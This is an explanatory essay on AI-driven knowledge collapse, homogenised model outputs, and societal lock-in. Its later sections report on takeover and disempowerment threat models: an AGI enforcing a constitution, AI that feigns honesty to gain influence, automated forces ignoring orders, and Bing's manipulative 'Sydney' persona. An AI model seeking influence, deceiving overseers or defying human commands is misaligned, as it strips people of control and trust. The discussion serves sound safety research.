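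Peterson's own test of four chatbots suggests that it is too strict to assume AI can never supply rare knowledge. He asked them what philosophers say human well-being depends on. With the simplest prompts, Aristotle accounted for as much as a fifth of the names and schools they mentioned. Adding the word "diverse" didn't help, but asking for lists from named regions, such as China or the Islamic world, did. On an index where 1 means every name appears equally often, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.86. Some of that rise was automatic, because asking about 34 regions amounts to asking 34 different questions. Still, the models could produce the rarer names if the user knew which region to ask about.

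### When people learn less

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the term to mean a loss of shared knowledge caused by people putting less effort into learning. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also a little about medicine in general, which colleagues can use. If AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession learns less. In the paper's model, general knowledge can eventually fall to zero while advice on individual cases remains good. This happens only if the advice is very accurate and people cut their effort sharply in response.

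Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version. If G is the stock of general knowledge, e the average effort, δ the share of knowledge lost each period and λ the amount that a unit of effort adds, then

G_{t+1} = (1 − δ) · G_t + λ · e

If effort e stays fixed, the stock of general knowledge settles at λ · e / δ, so halving the effort eventually halves the stock. Learning is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to build on, so a smaller stock can reduce effort and shrink the stock further.

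Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues didn't estimate the crucial number, which is how strongly effort responds to AI. The closest evidence they cite is from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. But programmers may have done the same reasoning in private chats, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and later shared the solutions.

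In Peterson's model, an AI that covers more of the distribution solves the problem of knowledge collapse, but in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a more accurate AI can make it worse. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the latter model. It may also help if people check for themselves when an AI's answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which an AI tracks a population's average belief. Easy copying did not make the population better off unless people could override the AI by relearning after a copied answer failed.

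### A loop between users' beliefs and a model's answers

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop in which models learn from what people write and people learn from models could fix a population on false beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, which is narrower than the lock-in of institutions or power.

In their mathematical model, each of n people makes repeated, noisy measurements of the same quantity. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by

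n · λ₁ · λ₂

If this product is above 1, the weight of early opinions grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate, so the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong value. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may shrink as the group grows. If the AI simply averaged its 100 users, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

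They also simulated the loop in text, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because one model played every part and the simulated people never received new evidence about the topics.

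### What chat records can show about cause

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4. It rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, although variety across all concepts fell in those conversations.

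They also tested whether the trend bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests the switch had an effect. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. For the last GPT-3.5 version, however, four of their six measures showed no statistically significant change. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower after version switches on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

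Even a clear bend would not show that the feedback loop caused it. A new version might refuse more requests or be better at coding, which would change what people wrote to it about, whether or not it had learned from their beliefs. What people wrote about may also differ from what they believed. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary.

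They propose randomized experiments, such as one that uses a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. An AI company could test the loop more directly by randomly giving users one of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on recent conversations.

### Better stories that are more alike

The evidence of causation is firmer for a single round of AI help. Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, in which some short-story writers had access to ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories by these writers more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But as a group, those stories were less varied. The analysis used 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, according to the published data.

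Both results can hold because stories can improve individually while becoming more alike. Suppose ten writers would each have had a different, mediocre idea, but AI gives six of them the same good one. Six stories improve, but the number of different ideas falls from ten to five. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* adds that writers who learn that their AI-assisted work gets better ratings have a reason to use AI more, which could reduce variety further. The experiment can't show whether years of using AI this way would change the ideas people have on their own.

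### Whether different models give the same answers

This loss of variety would be smaller if writers used different models and those models gave different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity in meaning between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

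Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. When the researchers selected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median score was still 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level they used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

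They also repeated the time test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and in 90.2% of a set the original team had shared with them. This count doesn't depend on similarity scores, so the concentration on one image looks real. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and a river is an obvious metaphor for people too.

Neither team collected answers from people, but *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people. On standard creativity tests, models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after adjustment for differences in structure. Together, the studies suggest that different models do tend towards the same ideas, but that the scores of 0.71 to 0.82 overstate how much.

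### How AI can widen what people encounter

Answers are narrow partly because of how people ask. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of answers, much as naming regions did in Peterson's test. A curious user can also ask for the best case against their own view, or for a summary of a debate conducted in a language they can't read.

Newer models also seem to offer more variety by default. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They split the answers into individual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated

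D = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. It rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

Web search still gave more varied claims than any of the models. The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average D of about 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. The average across all the models was about 940 when they answered from memory and about 1,600 when they looked up web pages first. The gain from looking up pages could shrink if AI text comes to dominate those pages. Smaller models gave more varied claims than larger ones, but D counts false claims as well as true ones, so greater variety isn't always an improvement.

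Looking up web pages also helped more on topics from the United States than on those from many other countries, probably because the search ran from a US location. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues tested, English-language answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia. They found no country where the reverse was true.

These figures describe what models and search engines can supply, but few people read 40 web pages or ask a question in 200 ways. Asking a chatbot may expose someone to more views if they would otherwise have read only the first search result, and to fewer if they would have spent a day in an archive. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or a search engine for several months and compare the range of views they can describe afterwards.

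## Lock-in: how it differs from model collapse and whether one leads to the other

If most people in a society get the same few views from chatbots, they can still change its course as long as enough of them want to and have the power to. Under lock-in, they lack that power. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed lock-in, mainly of values, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may one day set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts this shift from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims. *Value lock-in*, a short reference entry, defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

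MacAskill has since objected, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that definitions of that kind leave out a case he would count as lock-in, where rulers might remain able to change their society but never want to. He prefers a definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) On their definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards.

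Suppose ten constitutions each have a 10% chance of governing the world in the far future. After a war, two of them have a 49% chance each and the other eight share the remaining 2%. Lock-in has then occurred, even though nobody knows which of the two will win and the winner may still be amended for centuries. The definition has no sharp boundary, because people can disagree about how much uncertainty is "notable".

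It also leaves open whether anyone objects to the result. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between "enforced" and "undesired" dystopias. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world that everyone else rejects. In an undesired one, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but they can't coordinate to change it.

### How AI could make an institution last

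Rulers die, their heirs have other ideas and officials reinterpret their orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these sources of change. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant world power that wanted to preserve a constitution forever could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI authority over the AI systems and robots that do military and police work.
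3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that newer versions, which learn and change, still follow the constitution.

The last two steps avoid the information loss that causes model collapse, because copying a file of weights loses nothing. The archived model that lets a developer recover from collapse could also let a regime undo any change in its enforcers.

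The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a system would be stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that software is in a sense immortal too, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". Firms and cities also outlive their founders without keeping their values. Reloading the original addresses part of this objection, because stored weights don't drift. But the world would change, and an old AGI would have to apply its constitution to inventions and disputes unlike anything in its training. Its rulings could then move far from what its makers intended.

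The argument also assumes that someone can reliably align an AGI and gain enough power to put it in charge. Even people who take the argument seriously admit it is incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls the author's own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### Why dependence on a technology is usually not lock-in

Economists have long used "lock-in" in a weaker sense. The QWERTY keyboard survives partly because people have learned it, and a company may stay with a software supplier because moving its data would be expensive. In both cases, people could switch if they accepted the effort or expense. An insurer that has dismissed most of its claims staff is in a worse position, but it could still hire and train replacements over several years, or its customers could move to a rival that had kept its staff.

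The time scales are also very different. If people have a 1% chance each year of undoing an arrangement, it has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly chance would have to be below 0.007%. *What is lock-in?* gives the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini as examples of lock-in by people alone, but Hitler's lasted only 12 years, so these examples are better evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves than that they succeed.

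MacAskill replies that a regime can use a short period of security to obtain a longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government with a 10% chance of falling each decade has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. Suppose instead that it uses its first ten years to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage. It would then have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which total 10,230 years. This calculation assumes that each stage is as safe as the last despite being twice as long. MacAskill expects advanced technology to make that possible, for example through better forecasting and surveillance, but no past government has managed it.

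### Comparing the two

Researchers have standard ways to measure model collapse but not lock-in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking indirect signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These would measure AI's influence, but to measure lock-in, researchers would also have to know whether people could take that influence back.

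| | Model collapse | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The distribution a model has learned | How open a society's values, institutions or balance of power are to change |
| How to measure it | Test loss, variance or coverage of rare cases, compared with training on real data | No agreed measure; indirect signs of who makes decisions and who can reverse them |
| Time scale | A few rounds of training or many, depending on the data | Centuries or far longer |
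| Evidence | Proofs and repeated experiments, mostly on small models | Historical comparisons, theory and scenarios; no known case caused by AI |
| Reversibility | A developer can start again from archived data or an earlier model | Very unlikely, by definition |
| Remedy | Keep real data, add more and select synthetic data with an independent check | Keep rival institutions, ways to work without AI and people with the power to use them |

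When technical papers call model collapse irreversible, the claim concerns one line of models, each trained on the output of the last. A developer that kept the original data or an early model can start a new line by paying for another training run.

The developer can do this because it is outside the model. People under lock-in have to change their institutions from within, and having records of old constitutions doesn't give anyone the power to restore one.

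### Four cases

Either condition can occur without the other. Suppose several hospitals repeatedly train a model on synthetic patient records that earlier versions produced. After a few rounds, the model hardly ever generates a record of a certain rare disease. A doctor notices, and the hospitals train a new model on the real records they kept. The old model had collapsed, but the hospitals were in control throughout.

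The AGI that enforces a constitution is an example of lock-in without model collapse. Its operators collect fresh data from the real world, and its test loss falls every year, but it prevents every attempt to amend the constitution. A researcher who tested only the model would not detect the lock-in.

Model collapse and lock-in could occur together in a ministry that uses AI to decide disability claims and trains each version on the previous version's decisions. Rare medical conditions gradually disappear from the approved claims. Engineers could build a better model from old case files, but lock-in keeps the collapsed one in use. The ministry has dismissed its caseworkers, the law forbids any payment the system hasn't approved, and ministers judge the system by reports it writes itself. The collapse also makes the lock-in slightly harder to escape, because the people it harms no longer appear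 in the data that might have revealed the problem.

A publisher might translate most of its books with AI but still commission some human translations, test each new system against them, and be able to return to human translators within a few months. This is neither model collapse nor lock-in, because the publisher's models are sound and it can stop using AI, even though stopping would cost money.

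### An argument from AI correction to loss of control

The ministry's troubles began with decisions that could each have seemed reasonable at the time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control in a similar way, without any AI trying to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. People influence them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI replaced most human labor, the influence people have from being needed would fade, and their votes and purchases would probably carry less weight too.

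*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how attempts at correction could become part of the problem. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they care about, such as fewer crimes. For a while, people notice the difference and improve the measures. As the systems become more complex, improving the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning and "requires its own trial and error". An automated process then takes over and pursues a measurable goal of its own.

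Neither work sets out a formal argument that correcting AI with AI leads to a lasting loss of control, but together they suggest one with five premises:

1. Institutions come to depend on AI, both to do their work and to correct it.
2. The AI systems that check the work share errors with the systems that do it.
3. People lose the practical means to intervene.
4. Competition punishes those who withdraw.
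5. The resulting state sustains itself.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each of the five premises seems plausible. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. Small disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to very different conclusions, and nobody has reliable estimates of these chances.

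### Dependence and shared errors

Kulveit and colleagues expect dependence on AI to grow because companies that insist on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't. The shift could begin before AI can do a job, since people who expect automation have less reason to train for the work. They think AI decisions in government may become too complex for officials to review unaided, and that any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

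*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, questions whether this would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could give them more effective control over their future. That is a good reason not to count every act of delegation as a loss, but it doesn't suggest that people will delegate less, and the first premise is probably the safest of the five.

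For the second premise, there is already evidence that AI judges share blind spots. Kohli's panel of nine judges, for example, was equivalent to about two independent votes. Christiano raises a further concern about AI that seeks influence for itself. Such an AI has a good reason to appear helpful and honest, so giving more responsibility to systems that appear honest could reward the ones that are best at appearing so. Christiano calls attempts to suppress this kind of AI "immune systems". If AI becomes too sophisticated for people to judge, the immune system must itself be automated, and training could produce the same tendency to seek influence there. A second checker offers little protection if both checkers have learned that they are rewarded for looking good.

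The critical response argues that mildly misaligned AI would be unlikely to stay that way for long. People would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If these were honest enough to make progress, each improvement would help produce the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be deliberate power-seeking, a different and more familiar threat. The response also argues that people would probably notice AI that merely chased its own rewards without trying to hide it.

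However, this virtuous circle works only if someone can tell good alignment research from bad. A blind spot shared by all the reviewers could survive every round, much as repeated selection pulls a model towards its verifier's mistakes. The author accepts that an intermediate level of misalignment might persist. Good evidence therefore supports the second premise if it means that AI checks share some errors with the work they check. There is much less evidence that they would share the errors that matter most for control.

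### Who could still intervene

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. *What failure looks like* gives an example of where that could lead. Military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They try to respond, but they have to do so through the same kind of institutions, and the response fails too.

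Kulveit and colleagues describe a quieter version in which politicians still make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. As the colonoscopy studies showed, the evidence that people lose skills they already have is limited, so this premise depends more on institutions failing to train and keep enough people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control. The heads of governments and AI companies would still have formal authority, and if alignment worked, they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose it. People would also still own capital, so if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. The author thinks that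 everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Wealth may protect its owners less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which started out strong but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. They also warn that taxing AI to support citizens shifts the burden onto the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends the money. But earlier kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, so the monarchy is a poor example of a loss that nobody notices until it is too late.

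Even if the objection is right, lock-in could still happen. If a few dozen people controlled the AI systems that ran a country, everyone else could be unable to change how it was run. The result would be closer to Ord's enforced dystopia than to his undesired one, but it could last just as long.

### Whether competition prevents withdrawal

Both works predict that those who hold back on AI will lose out. In Christiano's story, some states "really put on the brakes" and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI's influence are useful mainly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it.

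The critical response expects coordination to be easier, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. A standard result about repeated games shows when that helps. Suppose that breaking an agreement brings a one-time gain g, then costs ℓ in every later round because the other side stops cooperating. If each further round takes place with probability δ, keeping the agreement pays when

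g ≤ ℓ · δ / (1 − δ)

With g = 3 and ℓ = 1, the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.75. But a government that thinks one rapid advance could permanently decide the contest doesn't expect many more rounds, which lowers δ. If δ falls to 0.5, the government gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. AI could also help sustain an agreement by detecting violations sooner, which would reduce g.

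*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author's reply to critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve such problems. AGI diplomats could end an arms race between their governments, or each could rush to commit to threats before the other did. The author is uncertain, and thinks the answer depends mainly on whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. No experiment has settled this for AI systems as capable as those in the argument.

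Companies can also lose customers to competitors because they use AI. If an airline's AI scheduling system strands passengers every week, they will book with another airline. This competitive pressure works when mistakes quickly hurt the company that makes them, but it works badly when the harm falls on outsiders or on a few unusual customers, or appears only after years of savings.

### Whether the state would sustain itself

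Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of control in different parts of society would reinforce one another. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby for weaker rules. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some countries funded by oil. AI policing could stop protests before they began. But the same connections can also help people keep control. For example, voters can elect a government that restrains companies, and newspapers can expose an agency that ignores the law. The paper describes how damage could spread but doesn't estimate how strong these effects are, so it can't establish whether the connections would do more to weaken human control or to preserve it.

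A slow process also leaves time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem much better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Christiano is less hopeful that they would agree there was a problem, because many people would be getting richer and the systems would be pursuing the appearance of prosperity as one of their easily measured goals.

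If humans lost all control, other things could still change, and an economy run by AI might be more turbulent than today's. Under the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, this would count as lock-in as long as one feature persisted, people's inability to influence events. Hanson's point that values tend to drift is therefore a weaker objection here than to the constitution-enforcing AGI. But turbulence could also give people chances to regain influence, if rival AI systems needed their support or some of the systems broke down. The claim of permanence depends on the fifth premise, which is the most speculative.

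### Would model collapse prevent lock-in?

A training loop can make a pattern persist without degrading the model. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and that text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The pattern has survived across models, but it isn't locked in, because developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it. Qiu and colleagues' proposed loop between users' beliefs and a model's answers also doesn't require the model to lose quality.

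Severe collapse would probably make lasting loss of control less likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If each new model were visibly worse than the last, companies would have less reason to dismiss their staff, and those that had kept theirs would gain an advantage.

Collapse limited to rare cases would have much less of this effect, because a system that serves 99.9% of people well and fails the rest may look like a success to those who could replace it. And if models failed widely only after people had lost the ability to run hospitals or power grids without them, the failure might do enormous damage before anyone could build a replacement. Christiano describes such a cascade of automation failures, but he attributes it to AI that behaves differently under stress or seeks influence,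 not to training on synthetic data.

Competent correction therefore seems more likely than model collapse to lead to lock-in. Suppose an agency replaces its AI system once a year's visible damage exceeds the cost of switching. That cost starts at 10 units and rises by 10 each year as experienced staff leave. If correction is poor, visible damage might start at 5 units and double every year. By year four it has reached 80, while switching costs 50, so the agency replaces the system. If correction is good, visible damage stays at 5 and the agency has no reason to switch. Then in year ten a rare fault causes 80 units of damage. Switching now costs 110, so the agency keeps the system, although the same damage in year four would have led it to switch.

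Christiano makes a related point about whole societies. If people deal well with small failures, they may never have the medium-sized ones that would have served as a warning. This isn't a reason to correct AI badly, because small failures do harm and might not lead to reform anyway. The agency could instead have spent part of its savings on keeping experienced staff. If that had held the cost of switching at 50, it could still have replaced the system in year ten.
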